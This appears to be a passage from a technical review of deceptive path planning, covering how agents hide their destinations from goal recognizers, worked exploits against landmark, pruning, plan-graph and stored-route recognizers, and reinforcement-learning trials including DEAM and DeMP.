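The same formula can choose moves for several agents together, so that they share the detours needed for deception. In one test, two agents had a joint energy budget of 1,500, of which they could use at most 450 for detours. The weight on deception rose until they had used half of that allowance, then fell. When one agent needed four times as much energy to move as the other, the more efficient agent made the larger detours. The plots come without route lengths. If the direct routes needed the remaining 1,050, using the full allowance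 would make the cost of deception about 43%.

The number of combinations the planner must compare at every update grows quickly with the number of agents. Two agents with 64 sequences each have 4,096 combinations, and four have nearly 17 million unless the planner discards most of them early. One test with four agents modelled a volleyball attack, in which three runners rush towards one side of the net to draw the blockers while the fourth keeps a lane open on the other side. The planner penalises any split other than three to one but does not fix which runner takes which role.

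Teams can also hide a destination by covering every alternative. In a 2005 experiment that Masters and Sardina describe, Philip Root and colleagues planned drone flights to scout a ground route while an enemy watched the drones. The drones flew over the chosen route and every other road that could carry military traffic, so the enemy could not tell which one mattered. With this method, the observer has no tipping point to find, but the flying distance grows with the size of the road network.

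## Recognizers that use landmarks, pruning or estimated costs, and how each can be misled

An observer who compares route costs must replan at every sighting, which can take minutes in a three-dimensional building or a task with many steps. Some recognizers save time by counting landmarks, discarding goals early, estimating costs or planning every route in advance. Price and colleagues have tested deceptive plans against a recognizer that uses landmarks to discard goals. The specific exploits for each shortcut were calculated from the published rules rather than observed in trials.

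### Counting landmarks

A landmark is a fact or place that every plan for a goal must include. If every road to the airport crosses a certain bridge, that bridge is a landmark for the airport. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi developed recognizers that list each goal's landmarks in advance, tick them off as the agent reaches them, and score each goal by the share ticked off:

score for g = landmarks of g reached / all landmarks of g

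Suppose the agent has reached 3 of the decoy's 4 landmarks and 1 of the real goal's 5. The scores are 0.75 and 0.20. Dividing each by their sum gives the decoy a probability of 0.79 and the real goal 0.21.

Once the observer has the list of landmarks, she doesn't need a planner. *Online Goal Recognition as Reasoning over Landmarks* (Vered, Pereira and colleagues, 2018) compared counting with the ratio formula. On 220 problems in a three-dimensional test environment, the ratio formula took about 105 seconds per problem and counting took 0.02 seconds. Counting put the right goal first 21.7% of the time and the ratio formula 20.2%. Counting was also more accurate on five of the seven other tasks that both methods completed. It trailed the ratio formula most on a kitchen task, where it put the right goal first 24% of the time, compared with 45% for the ratio formula.

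The published algorithm never removes a landmark from the reached set, so a landmark still counts after the agent turns away. If the agent in the example then heads for the real goal, the decoy's score stays at 0.75. The real goal's score rises to 0.40 and then 0.60, and passes the decoy's only when the agent reaches the fourth of the real goal's five landmarks. The single-observation formula has the opposite problem, because it ignores where the agent has been.

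A deceiver should pass all but the last of the decoy's landmarks, because the recognizer discards a goal once the agent has passed its last landmark. If the decoy has more landmarks than the real goal, the decoy then scores higher until the agent reaches the real goal's last landmark, which is often the goal itself. For example, passing 5 of the decoy's 6 landmarks gives it a score of 0.83, while passing 4 of the real goal's 5 gives 0.80. The extra distance depends on the map and can be close to zero if the decoy's bridges and gates lie on the way to the real goal.

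A deceiver's best target depends on how the recognizer counts landmarks. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) calculates the share of landmarks reached for each part of a goal, then combines the shares. If a decoy has two parts, one with a single landmark and the other with nine, reaching the single landmark gives the decoy 50% under a simple average. *Leveraging Planning Landmarks for Hybrid Online Goal Recognition* (2023) uses the share of all the goal's landmarks, which would give 10%.

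*The More the Merrier?!* (2020) describes a version that weights each landmark by 1 divided by the number of goals that have it, so landmarks that few goals share count for more. Suppose that, in the worked example, the one landmark reached for the real goal is also one of the decoy's three. That landmark is the only evidence for the real goal and now counts half as much, so the decoy's probability rises from 0.79 to 0.87.

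*Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (2016) also counts landmarks that the observer didn't see if they must have come before one that she did. A single well-chosen action can therefore add several landmarks to a decoy's count.

For navigation, Vered and colleagues use the area around each goal as its landmark, bounded by the nearest visible walls. The recognizer ranks a goal first while the agent is in that goal's area and discards it when the agent leaves. According to the text, a discarded goal can return if the agent backtracks, but the printed algorithm restores a goal only if its landmark is missing from the set of reached landmarks, and it never removes landmarks from that set. A second version, which adds the ratio formula, discards goals permanently and assumes that agents don't backtrack.

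An agent can therefore enter the area around its real goal, step out and go back in, and the observer will never consider that goal again. Going 1 unit outside the area adds 2 units to the journey. However, entering the area the first time may reveal the goal to an observer who acts quickly. Even when nobody was trying to deceive, the rule had discarded the real goal at about 22% of observations in the three-dimensional tests.

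### Discarding goals the agent turns away from

Vered and Kaminka's recognizer uses the ratio formula but skips some of the planning. *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* gives two rules for each new observation:

- If the agent is closer to the stored route for the leading goal than to any other stored route, keep the stored routes and trim off the parts it has passed.
- Otherwise, plan new routes, but first discard any goal for which the agent's latest movement makes too wide an angle with the stored route. The tests used a limit of 120 degrees.

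*Online Recognition of Navigation Goals Through Goal Mirroring* (Vered and Kaminka, 2017) justifies these rules by assuming that the agent is taking a nearly shortest path. For agents that do, the rules save time and improve accuracy. With 10 well-separated locations, the rules reduced the average number of planner calls from 265 to 91 and the time from 105 seconds to 36. The right goal ranked first 40% of the time instead of 20%, mainly because the recognizer had discarded rival goals. With 19 locations, some of them close together, the rules still halved the time, but accuracy rose only from 20% to 26%.

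*Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* calls permanently discarding a goal "a risky decision" because, if that goal was the right one, the recognizer can't find it even with every observation. On the example map, the agent can cause this mistake with one step. It starts at (0, 0) and moves 1 unit to the right. That movement makes an angle of about 127 degrees with the route to the real goal and 53 degrees with the route to the decoy, so the recognizer discards the real goal and keeps the decoy. The agent then walks straight to the real goal, traveling 11.6 units in total instead of 10, which is 16% farther. A step of 0.1 units would also work if the observer's sightings are close enough together to record it, and would add less than 2% to the distance.

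If the observer uses both rules, the agent should take this step while the real goal is ranked first. Otherwise, the recognizer may keep its stored routes and never check the angles. A short move towards the real goal beforehand would move it to first place.

On open ground, a deceiver gains little from the recognizer keeping stored routes, because an agent that heads for its real goal soon comes closer to that goal's stored route. Walls make the rule easier to exploit, since the recognizer measures only geometric distance. An agent could walk to its real goal along a corridor separated from the decoy's stored route only by a wall. If the stored route to the real goal runs elsewhere, the rule would not make the recognizer plan again.

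### Estimating costs from a plan graph

For tasks other than navigation, an observer can estimate costs without finding complete plans. *A Fast Goal Recognition Technique based on Interaction Estimates* (E-Martín, R-Moreno and Smith, 2015) uses a plan graph, which alternates layers of facts and actions. The first layer contains the facts at the start, the second contains every action those facts allow, and the third contains every fact those actions could produce. The estimated cost of a fact is the lowest cost of any action that produces it, including the cost of meeting that action's requirements.

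Simply adding up the costs of several facts can give the wrong total, because an action may help with two of them or undo one while producing another. E-Martín and colleagues therefore add a correction for each pair of facts:

I(p, q) = cost(p and q) − cost(p) − cost(q)

The correction is negative if achieving the two facts together has a lower cost than achieving them separately, positive if they interfere with each other, and infinite if they can't both be true.

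After each observed action, the program removes everything the action rules out, re-estimates the costs, and puts the change in each goal's cost into Ramírez and Geffner's formula. To calculate this change, E-Martín and colleagues subtract the goal's plain optimal cost, as Masters and Sardina did two years later.

The estimates can still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the estimated cost of a goal falls from 6 to 5 when the plan has to include the observed actions, although an extra requirement can never lower the true minimum cost. The correct difference is zero, so the error raises the goal's score from 0.50 to 0.73.

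In the block-stacking tests, when the observer saw every action, recognition took about 1 second with estimated costs and 705 seconds with an optimal planner. Both methods always ranked the correct goal first or tied for first. When the observer saw only half the actions, the optimal planner still always did so, but the estimates did so only 40% of the time. This fell to 13% when the observer saw a tenth of the actions. On a grid task, the estimates took longer than the optimal planner whenever the observer saw half the actions or fewer.

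A deceiver can exploit the graph's limited depth. Suppose the real goal is at the left end of a corridor, five cells from the start, and the decoy is at the right end, three cells from the start. The program stops adding layers once the estimates settle, which should take five or six layers of moves. If the agent first steps right, it needs seven moves in total to reach the real goal. The graph doesn't extend that far, so the program gives the real goal an infinite cost and a probability of zero. The agent walks seven cells instead of five, so its path is 40% longer.

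E-Martín and colleagues also tested a version that extends the graph again after removing the impossible parts, which would bring the real goal back. It was no more accurate overall in their tests, and they suggest that the discarded goals were too unlikely to matter. But their agents followed ordinary plans, and a deceiver could make sure that the recognizer discarded the real goal.

### Comparing the agent with stored routes

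Tesch, Amado and Meneguzzi (2023), in *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space*, do all the planning before the agent moves. Their program stores one or more timed routes to each goal. At each sighting, it measures the straight-line distance between the agent and the place where someone following the stored route would be at that moment. It then averages these distances over all the sightings so far. With one stored route per goal, the score is:

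score for g = 1 − e^(−1/d), where d is the average distance

On maps from *StarCraft*, the program's calculations during observation took about 0.04 seconds with five or more routes per goal, compared with about 10,000 seconds for the ratio formula. About 42% of the program's answers were right with one route per goal and 50% with 20, compared with 41% for the ratio formula. For other tasks, the program measures the distance between two situations by counting the facts that differ. On those tasks, 39% of its answers were right with one stored plan per goal and 49% with ten, compared with 47% for the ratio formula.

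Tesch and colleagues knew of Masters and Sardina's proof that the latest position is enough to rank goals on a map. They averaged over the whole route anyway to reduce the effect of noisy sightings, so an agent's early steps still affect the ranking long after it has changed direction.

Suppose the agent on the example map walks halfway to the decoy, to (3, 4), and then straight to the real goal, at the speed the stored routes assume, and that each stored route remains at its goal after reaching it. The decoy ranks first until the agent is about 1.3 units from the real goal. With the single-observation formula, the same route stops deceiving the recognizer 6.6 units from the real goal.

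If the agent reaches the decoy first, the decoy still has a probability of 0.63 when the agent arrives at the real goal. The agent would have to wait there for the time it takes to walk 5 more units before the two goals became equally probable. Tesch and colleagues' test agents took efficient routes, so their trials don't measure this weakness.

### Trials of deceptive plans in three kinds of task

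Price and colleagues tested 13 strategies on ten problems in each of three areas: a grid with keys and padlocks, stacking lettered blocks, and delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. Each problem had three candidate goals. They used two recognizers, one based on the ratio formula and one that combined the formula with landmarks.

The baseline strategy heads for the candidate goal nearest to the real one before turning to the real goal. Four strategies use landmarks:

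- Similar goal: achieve the goal that shares the most landmarks with the real goal, then go to the real goal.
- Shared landmarks: reach only the landmarks that those two goals share, then go to the real goal.
- Combined landmarks: reach the shared landmarks, then the decoy's own, then the real goal's own.
- Common landmarks: reach the real goal's landmarks in order of how many candidate goals need them.

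The other eight strategies pass through a place chosen for its position among the goals. A centroid has the lowest average cost to the goals, and a minimum covering state has the lowest maximum cost to any goal. On the example map, the minimum covering state is (0, 8), which is also the tipping point. Price and colleagues also tried places that maximise these costs, and versions that leave out the real goal or consider only the real goal and the one closest to the start.

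The table gives the extra cost of selected strategies, calculated from the mean plan costs. In each pair of percentages, the first is the share of the plan during which the ratio formula did not rank the real goal first, and the second is the same share for the recognizer with landmarks.

| Strategy | Grid: extra cost | Grid: not first | Blocks: extra cost | Blocks: not first | Deliveries: extra cost | Deliveries: not first |
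|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan | – | 72 / 31 | – | 54 / 33 | – | 44 / 40 |
| Nearest goal first | 106% | 92 / 83 | 121% | 87 / 79 | 55% | 90 / 91 |
| Similar goal | 129% | 88 / 85 | 174% | 89 / 79 | 63% | 90 / 91 |
| Shared landmarks | 0% | 72 / 31 | 63% | 61 / 40 | 28% | 64 / 40 |
| Combined landmarks | 132% | 88 / 84 | 220% | 80 / 67 | 104% | 81 / 86 |
| Common landmarks | 0% | 72 / 31 | 115% | 67 / 37 | 30% | 45 / 40 |
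| Centroid, all goals | 59% | 79 / 69 | 35% | 60 / 42 | 22% | 48 / 41 |
| Centroid, without real goal | 71% | 85 / 73 | 58% | 60 / 57 | 67% | 83 / 78 |
| Covering state, all goals | 62% | 76 / 52 | 83% | 60 / 42 | 12% | 51 / 44 |
| Covering state, real and closest | 21% | 85 / 75 | 50% | 65 / 41 | 17% | 69 / 54 |

The row for optimal plans is the baseline for the other figures. On the grid, the ratio formula already failed to rank the real goal first for 72% of an optimal plan, so going to the nearest goal first added only 20 percentage points. The recognizer with landmarks failed for only 31% of an optimal plan, and the same strategy raised that to 83%.

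Price and colleagues report that two landmark strategies deceived this recognizer more than the baseline did on the grid, but only by one or two percentage points over ten problems, and both had higher plan costs. Their stronger result comes from the block-stacking problems, where reaching common landmarks first more than doubled the plan cost and gained only 4 points against the recognizer with landmarks.

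On the grid, the strategy with the best trade-off between deception and extra cost used the covering state for the real goal and the goal closest to the start. It raised the second recognizer's failures from 31% to 75% while adding 21% to the plan's cost. Yet on Price and colleagues' own measure, the deception score, this strategy got only 0.10, while going to the nearest goal first got 0.50. The score is the share of actions that are deceptive divided by the share of the plan's cost that is extra. On a plain grid without diagonal moves, every deceptive step adds exactly two steps, one away from the goal and one back. The score is therefore 0.5 for any route with a detour and zero for any shortest route. It doesn't count deception achieved by choosing an ambiguous shortest route, which may be how the covering state did so well.

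Finding these places can be slow. In the delivery problems, generating a plan that used this covering state took 66 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for the similar-goal strategy and 0.6 seconds for an optimal plan.

### Using the same route against a different recognizer

Price and colleagues' trial shows that the same plans can work against two observers. Because they built those plans without using any recognizer, the trial doesn't show whether a plan designed for one observer will fool another. Xu and colleagues' 2020 tests address that question more directly. Routes planned against the single-observation formula also deceived a different recognizer on game maps, but less reliably on a small grid.

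The example map shows how much the choice of recognizer can matter. The table gives the calculated distance left to the real goal once the observer ranks that goal first and keeps it there. The pruning column assumes the observer uses the ratio formula and checks the 120-degree limit at every sighting. The last column uses one stored route per goal, with the same assumptions about speed and waiting as before.

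| Route | Cost of deception | Single-observation formula | Pruning | Stored routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit right, then to the real goal | 16% | 9.1 | Never | 7.6 |
| Up the centre line to (0, 8), then left | 40% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Halfway to the decoy, then to the real goal | 48% | 6.6 | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| By way of the decoy | 120% | 6.0 | Never | Not before arrival |

The single step to the right completely defeats the pruning rule but does little against the other recognizers. Turning back halfway to the decoy works very well against stored routes but badly against pruning. Going all the way to the decoy is more reliable because it takes the agent far enough from the real goal for the pruning rule to discard that goal, but the journey is more than twice as long.

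The centre-line route gives the same result in every column. An agent bound for the decoy could take the same first 8 units, so those steps can't reveal the real goal to any recognizer that treats the two goals alike. Price and colleagues describe a method by Kulkarni and colleagues that applies this idea when the planner doesn't know which recognizer the observer will use. The method follows the same plan for every candidate goal until the last possible moment.

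## Trials in which the planner or the observer learns

Following the same plan for every candidate goal works only if the planner knows the map and can calculate its plans in advance. A planner that doesn't know the map can learn a deceptive route by trial and error. Observers can also learn, by training a recognizer on recorded routes instead of using a formula.

### Learning a value for every move

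In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. It often stores what it learns as values Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a at location s and making the best choices afterwards. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a separate set of values for each candidate goal. The reward for reaching the goal was 10,000, and the penalty was 1 for each straight step and √2 for each diagonal step.

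The planner also uses these values to model the observer. For each goal, it compares every step the agent has taken with the best step available at the time:

Δ = Σ [Q(s, a) − max Q(s, a′)], summed over the steps so far

Here a′ is any action the agent could have taken at s. The total is zero if every step was optimal for that goal, and it falls with each suboptimal step. The goal's probability is proportional to e^Δ times its prior. On the example map, a first step of 1 unit to the right makes the trip to the real goal about 1.6 units longer and the trip to the decoy 0.4 units longer, so the decoy's probability rises to about 0.77.

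If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, this total is the plain-cost difference with its sign reversed. The modelled observer therefore still misses detours, which cancel out when she compares two goals. Values have the advantage of also working for tasks where the same action can have different outcomes.

Liu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing actions. Their *ambiguity model* considers only actions that bring the agent closer to the real goal, and picks the one that leaves the observer's probabilities with the highest entropy. (The printed formula minimises entropy, but the text makes clear that they meant to maximise it.) On the example map, this rule would take the agent up the centre line to (0, 8) and then left. With several decoys, the agent tends to zigzag between them, so the planner ignores any decoy if the next move would take the agent away from it.

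Their *irrationality model* adds the action's value for the real goal to a measure of how wasteful the whole route looks under its most favourable explanation. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the waste counts. This reverses the purpose of Masters and Sardina's rationality measure, since the agent seeks the kind of behaviour that the measure was meant to flag.

The computer trial used 40 path-planning problems on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells, with three or five candidate goals, and 10 maps from a Pacman game. At every tenth of each route, a cost-based recognizer estimated the probability of each candidate goal. Liu and colleagues subtracted the real goal's probability from the leading decoy's and averaged the results. The average was −0.24 for an honest agent, −0.16 for the ambiguity model, −0.13 for the irrationality model with a weight of 0.3, and −0.009 with a higher weight,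 which the paper gives as 0.5 in some places and 0.6 in others. On average, even the most deceptive agent only brought the leading decoy about level with the real goal.

The ambiguity model's advantage over honesty is also statistically weak. Its p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after the usual correction for three comparisons. However, the test seems to treat the routes as independent, even though every agent ran on the same maps. Comparing the agents map by map might have given a clearer answer.

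The irrationality model scored better, but some of its routes were more than four times as long as the shortest one. The score may also overstate how well it deceives, because the checkpoints fall at fixed shares of the route the agent actually walked. An agent that wanders for most of its journey before heading for its goal will look ambiguous at most of them. In Masters and Sardina's terms, it deceives longer but not necessarily further.

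### Sixty-nine forewarned participants

Liu and colleagues also showed the path-planning routes to 69 paid online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They told the participants that the agent might be hiding its destination. Each participant saw 38 partial routes, cut off at 25%, 50% or 75%, and estimated how likely each destination was. There were 480 partial routes in all, so each got only five or six judgements.

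After seeing a quarter of the route, the participants did little better than guessing. They were less accurate overall than the recognizer, even when the agent was honest. The deceptive routes misled them more with five goals than with three. With three goals and 75% of the route visible, they identified the ambiguity model's goal slightly more accurately than the honest agent's, but the difference was under three percentage points and Liu and colleagues attributed it to noise.

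Early in the honest routes, participants on average rated a wrong destination above the real one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the warning made people suspect a feint. That seems plausible, but every participant got the warning, so the experiment can't separate suspicion from difficulty in judging distances on a map with obstacles. The deceptive routes still misled people at the 75% mark, by which point the recognizer ranked the real goal ahead on average. Participants received a flat fee of four dollars and spent about 18 seconds on each judgement, and people with more at stake might have taken more care.

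### Learning without a map

For path planning, Liu and colleagues computed their values from a complete model of the map. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, tried to learn the values by exploration instead and found that the ambiguity model failed. Each set of values came from a learner trained to reach one goal without deception, which explored little beyond the direct route to that goal. A deceptive route runs between the direct routes. On the example map, the two learners would explore the slanting lines to the two goals and rarely visit the centre line, where the deceptive agent needs accurate values.

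The deceptive exploration ambiguity model (DEAM) explores deceptively from the start of training. At each step, the learner for each goal proposes a move. DEAM discards moves that don't make enough progress towards the real goal and favours the one that leaves the observer least certain of the goal. Every learner then trains on the result. Early in training, when the learners' value estimates are still unreliable, DEAM chooses among the proposals more randomly. Because it compares only a few proposals, it also works when an agent can move in any direction at any speed.

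The table gives averages for the 40 grid problems that Liu and colleagues used. The last column comes from a separate pursuit trial on those maps.

| Agent | Route cost | Probability of real goal | Steps after last deceptive point | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60.6 | 0.74 | 29.0 | 64.5% |
| Ambiguity model, values from the map | 69.7 | 0.65 | 21.8 | 57.1% |
| Ambiguity model, values from exploration | 124 | 0.61 | 80.0 | 79.5% |
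| DEAM | 76.1 | 0.62 | 24.9 | 54.0% |

The exploring version of the ambiguity model had the lowest probability for the real goal, partly because it sometimes never reached that goal. DEAM's path costs were about 26% higher than the honest agent's. Lewis and Miller's introduction gives smaller figures than the averages in their table: 1.1 times the optimal cost for DEAM rather than 1.26, and 1.6 times for the exploring ambiguity model rather than 2.05. A few very long routes could explain the difference if the smaller figures are medians. DEAM also left less of its route exposed than the honest agent, though on these maps the difference was only borderline significant in the published test. In the continuous version, DEAM's path costs were 38% higher than the honest agent's, and the reduction in exposed steps was clearer.

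In the pursuit trial, a pirate heads for whichever goal a cost-based recognizer ranks first, and captures the agent if it reaches the real goal before the agent does. DEAM reduced captures by about 10 percentage points compared with an honest agent. It beat the map-based ambiguity model by only 3 points in 400 trials each, a difference that could easily be chance.

Lewis and Miller had expected a bigger improvement, and they found two ways deception backfired. Sometimes the agent took a detour that lowered the real goal's probability without changing which goal ranked first, so the pirate kept going the same way and the detour wasted time. At other times the agent made a decoy rank first, but the decoy lay on the pirate's route to the real goal. Entropy doesn't measure either problem, because it depends only on the observer's probabilities and not on her position or next action. A decoy straight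 beyond the real goal requires no detour, but it can be similarly useless if the pirate has to pass the real goal to reach it.

Adding random noise to the learning process can also hide an agent's rewards. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) argues that noise makes the rewards the agent collects erratic, and reports that a deceptive algorithm protects privacy better than noise or earlier deceptive methods.

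### Training on six small maps

DEAM must be retrained for each new map. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024), in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, trained planners that also work on maps they weren't trained on. A graph neural network computes a description of each location by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring locations, so the same network can run on a graph of any size. Fatemi and colleagues trained one network for simulation and another for dissimulation, using three 8-by-8 grids and three 16-by-16 grids, each with one decoy.

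The network receives information only about places near the agent, usually those within four steps. For each place, the input includes the distance to the real goal, the distance to the decoy, whether the agent has been there and how much time remains. On a grid with walls, finding the shortest distances to the goals requires knowing the whole map, so the input depends on more than the agent's immediate surroundings.

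For simulation, the agent earns a bonus at each step equal to the decoy's probability minus the real goal's. The modelled observer uses only the start and the current location. For dissimulation, the entropy-like score from earlier work gave too weak a signal far from the goals, and Fatemi and colleagues replaced it with this one:

bonus = 1 − |distance to decoy − distance to real goal| / distance between the goals

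On the example map, this gives 1 on the centre line and 0 at either goal. But it ignores the distances from the start, so it has the same weakness as the receding-horizon planner's rule when the agent starts nearer the decoy.

The agent collects the bonus at each location only once, which removes the incentive to walk in circles, and it loses all its bonuses if it misses a deadline. During training, the deadline varied between the length of the shortest route and that of the route through the decoy. Changing the deadline after training therefore adjusts how deceptive the agent is. With no spare steps, the agent goes straight to the real goal, and it swings further towards the decoy as the spare steps increase to 30, 60 and 90. The deadline can change even halfway through a journey, without retraining or replanning.

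The same networks steered an agent through a simulated forest, where it could detect only nearby trees and used straight-line distances to the goals. When Fatemi and colleagues moved the decoy during the journey, the agent sometimes followed an S-shaped path towards the old decoy and then the new one. But with more time for dissimulation, it eventually just added small bends to its path to use up the steps.

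These results show that the networks learned the intended kind of route, but most of the evidence is learning curves and pictures. Fatemi and colleagues chose the starts and goals for the larger grids by hand to show the method at its best, and they did not test the routes on a separate recognizer. The shape of the routes carries over to new maps, but it is still unknown whether the deception carries over equally well.

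### Misleading a neural network

The observers in these trials all used formulas, except for Liu and colleagues' participants. *Leveraging Adversarial Machine Learning Techniques for Deceptive Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Nichols, 2022) tested routes on an observer that had learned from examples. The observer was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and retains information from earlier items. It was trained on 40,000 nearly optimal paths to five candidate goals on a fixed map.

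Researchers can make an image classifier fail by changing a few pixels. Doing this to a finished path is harder, because the altered path might pass through an obstacle or require a turn that the vehicle can't make. Nichols therefore built the deception into the planning. His vehicle moves at constant speed and has a minimum turning radius. His planner is a modified RRT*, which grows a tree of possible paths from randomly chosen points and reconnects branches when it finds a better way to reach them.

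The planner doesn't have access to the observer's network. It trains a substitute of the same design on a different set of 40,000 paths, then uses the substitute's probabilities to adjust the cost of each stretch of path:

cost per metre = 1 − αD

Here D measures the deception, either as entropy or as the leading decoy's probability minus the real goal's, and α sets its weight. With α at 0.6, a metre counts as 0.46 where the leading decoy's probability is 0.9 higher than the real goal's, and as 1.6 where the network gives the real goal a probability of 1. The planner then searches for the path with the lowest total in the usual way.

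An LSTM's output depends on the whole path, unlike the ranking from the single-observation formula, so the planner has to recalculate the probabilities for everything further along whenever it reconnects a branch. With an LSTM, RRT* also loses its usual guarantee of approaching the best possible path as it runs longer.

On near-optimal paths, the observer's network ranked the real goal first 46% of the time, averaged over the whole path. Simulation reduced this to 10%, with paths at most 16% longer than optimal. A random guess among the five goals would be right 20% of the time, so these paths actively misled the network. The network also did not reach high accuracy near the end of the path, where a cost-based recognizer would have identified the real goal. The radius of maximum probability therefore doesn't protect an observer who uses a learned recognizer.

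Nichols's comparison with plain RRT suggests that part of this success came from the network having trained only on efficient paths, which left it inaccurate on any other kind. RRT also grows a random tree, but it does nothing to make the paths shorter or deceptive. Its paths were about 40% longer than optimal, and the network's accuracy on them was only 17%. The entropy version of the deceptive planner got close to the same accuracy with shorter paths, so its advantage over RRT was mainly efficiency. Only the simulation version did clearly better than RRT.

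In a pursuit trial with 500 paths for each planner, the vehicle reached its goal before the pirate 52.8% of the time with ordinary RRT*, 75.4% with simulation and 74% with entropy. Both improvements are about twice DEAM's, but the two trials used different vehicles, recognizers and starting positions for the pirate. Nichols also simulated a delivery drone flying at 90 metres per second over a square 10 kilometres across. Simulation reduced the recognizer's accuracy from 47% to 19% and made the paths 29% longer, while entropy reduced it to 27% and made them 22% longer.

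The planner's substitute for the observer's network had the same design and learned from the same kind of data on the same map, so it was probably a very good one. Nichols also points out that his observer expects efficient paths, not deceptive ones. An obvious response would be to add some deceptive paths to the observer's training data.

### An observer who retrains after every trip

An observer who watches a convoy make regular deliveries builds up a record of its routes and destinations. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, presented in May 2026, tests what happens when the observer uses that record. The main trials use grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells, with large obstacles and five candidate goals, although an appendix describes all the maps as 49 by 49. Each run has 400 trips, and the results cover 100 runs with different random seeds.

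The observer is again an LSTM. Before the first trip, it trains on shortest paths from the same maps. During each trip, it receives the first 40% to 60% of the route and gives a probability for each goal. After the trip, it receives the complete route and the real goal and makes one small adjustment to its parameters. The agent then receives the probabilities the observer gave.

The results appear only as graphs, so their direction is clearer than their size. The ambiguity model did well at first because the network had never trained on deceptive routes. But the model's routes followed a largely fixed pattern, and the network learned to associate the start of a route with its destination. DEAM also lost its effect, and by the last trip the network was identifying the real goal early in the route for both models.

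Adjusting the agent's policy after every trip helped only for a while. The agent learns from the observer it has just faced, but the observer retrains before the next trip, so the agent's adjustment is always one trip out of date. The paper calls this adaptation lag.

### Preparing for the next version of the observer

The proposed remedy, Deceptive Meta Planning or DeMP, makes two kinds of adjustment. After each trip, it changes the policy to earn more reward. Apart from the usual reward for travelling efficiently, the agent earns:

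deception reward = (1 − probability of the real goal) × reward for reaching it

If the goal is worth 100 and the observer gives it a probability of 0.3, the deception reward is 70. Another term penalises the agent when the observer's probabilities are far from equal. The two terms can conflict, because when the observer is certain of a decoy, the agent receives both the full reward and the full penalty.

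The other adjustment comes after every second trip and changes the policy from which the next pair of trips will start. Let θ₀ be the parameters of that starting policy and θ₂ the parameters after two trips' worth of adjustments. DeMP changes θ₀ so as to reduce the loss at θ₂:

θ₀ ← θ₀ − b × (gradient of the loss at θ₂ with respect to θ₀)

The number b controls the size of the change. DeMP looks for a starting policy that will do well after it has adapted, instead of one that would have done well on the last trip.

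DeMP kept the real goal's probability lower than any other method throughout the 400 trips, with slightly longer routes. It also did best in a pursuit trial on 49 by 49 grids with dense obstacles, which used the agents and observers as they were after 50, 200 and 400 trips. The pirates caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but DeMP deteriorated more slowly than the others.

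The explanation for this advantage is less convincing than the result. In the paper's theorem, the full gradient includes a term for how the agent's route will change the observer's parameters when she retrains. An agent that followed this term would choose routes that taught her something misleading. But to calculate the term, the agent would need to know her parameters and how she updates them, and it receives only her probabilities. The program also leaves out second-order terms to save computation. The proof covers one trip between changes to the starting policy, and in the trials that setting did about as well as ordinary trip-by-trip learning.

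DeMP's routes may work simply because they vary. In a plot of route shapes, the trip-by-trip learner's routes form a tight cluster, while DeMP's spread out over time. An observer would also find it hard to learn from an agent that chose at random from a collection of deceptive routes, but the trials didn't include such an agent.

The paper also describes DeMP's starting policy in two ways. In the description of the method, the agent first learns to imitate about 10,000 routes from the ambiguity model. In the discussion of results, DeMP and the trip-by-trip learner both start out honest. The graphs show DeMP ahead of the ambiguity model from the beginning, which would be surprising if it started out honest. But the paper also says that DeMP's routes begin close to optimal, which would be odd if it had learned to imitate deceptive ones. The difference matters because a deceptive starting policy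 gives the agent a head start that doesn't come from the two-level method.

It is also unclear whether the real goal changes during a run. According to one sentence in the appendix, the program chooses the goal again for every trip, but according to another, it chooses a start and goal once per experiment. If the goal never changed, an observer could ignore the route and name the agent's previous destination.

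### What the agent gets to know

DeMP requires the agent to see the observer's probabilities after every trip, but an observer planning an ambush has no reason to reveal them. If someone spotted the assassin, the convoy might find out where he had waited, but that would reveal only the observer's leading guess. The crew of a cash truck, one of the paper's examples, would usually learn nothing from a trip on which nobody attacked. The trials don't show how much of DeMP's advantage would remain with such limited feedback. An observer who knew that the agent was learning from her predictions could also publish false ones. Equilibrium models allow for this kind of move by having each side plan for the other's best response.

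The observer in these trials is also a fairly weak learner. She adjusts once after each trip, using only the latest route, when she could keep all 400 routes and retrain on them. That would make it harder for DeMP to benefit from changing the kind of routes it plans, because she would still have examples of the old kind.

If the destination does change from trip to trip, the agent can defend itself without feedback by taking the same opening stretch whatever its goal, as an agent does on the centre line of the example map. An observer who sees at most 60% of the route could then retrain as often as she liked and learn only how often the agent visits each goal, provided the routes are identical over the part she sees. On a map with five scattered goals, the shared stretch might add a lot of distance. The 2026 trials don't include this strategy, so they don't show whether DeMP's routes give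 the same protection with less added distance.

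## Experiments with human observers

A controller tracking the convoy may just look at its route and guess, without using a formula. Every observer in this report so far has been a program, except for Liu and colleagues' 69 forewarned participants, who judged even honest routes less accurately than a recognizer did. Since 2006, other researchers have asked people to invent deceptive routes and to guess where such routes lead.

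### Deceptive routes drawn by hand

For *Recognizing Deception in Trajectories* (2006), Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson asked 25 graduate students to draw routes on paper from a starting point to one of three circles. The students drew the route they would normally take on some sheets, while on others they were told to be creative and reach the target without revealing it to an imaginary surveillance system.

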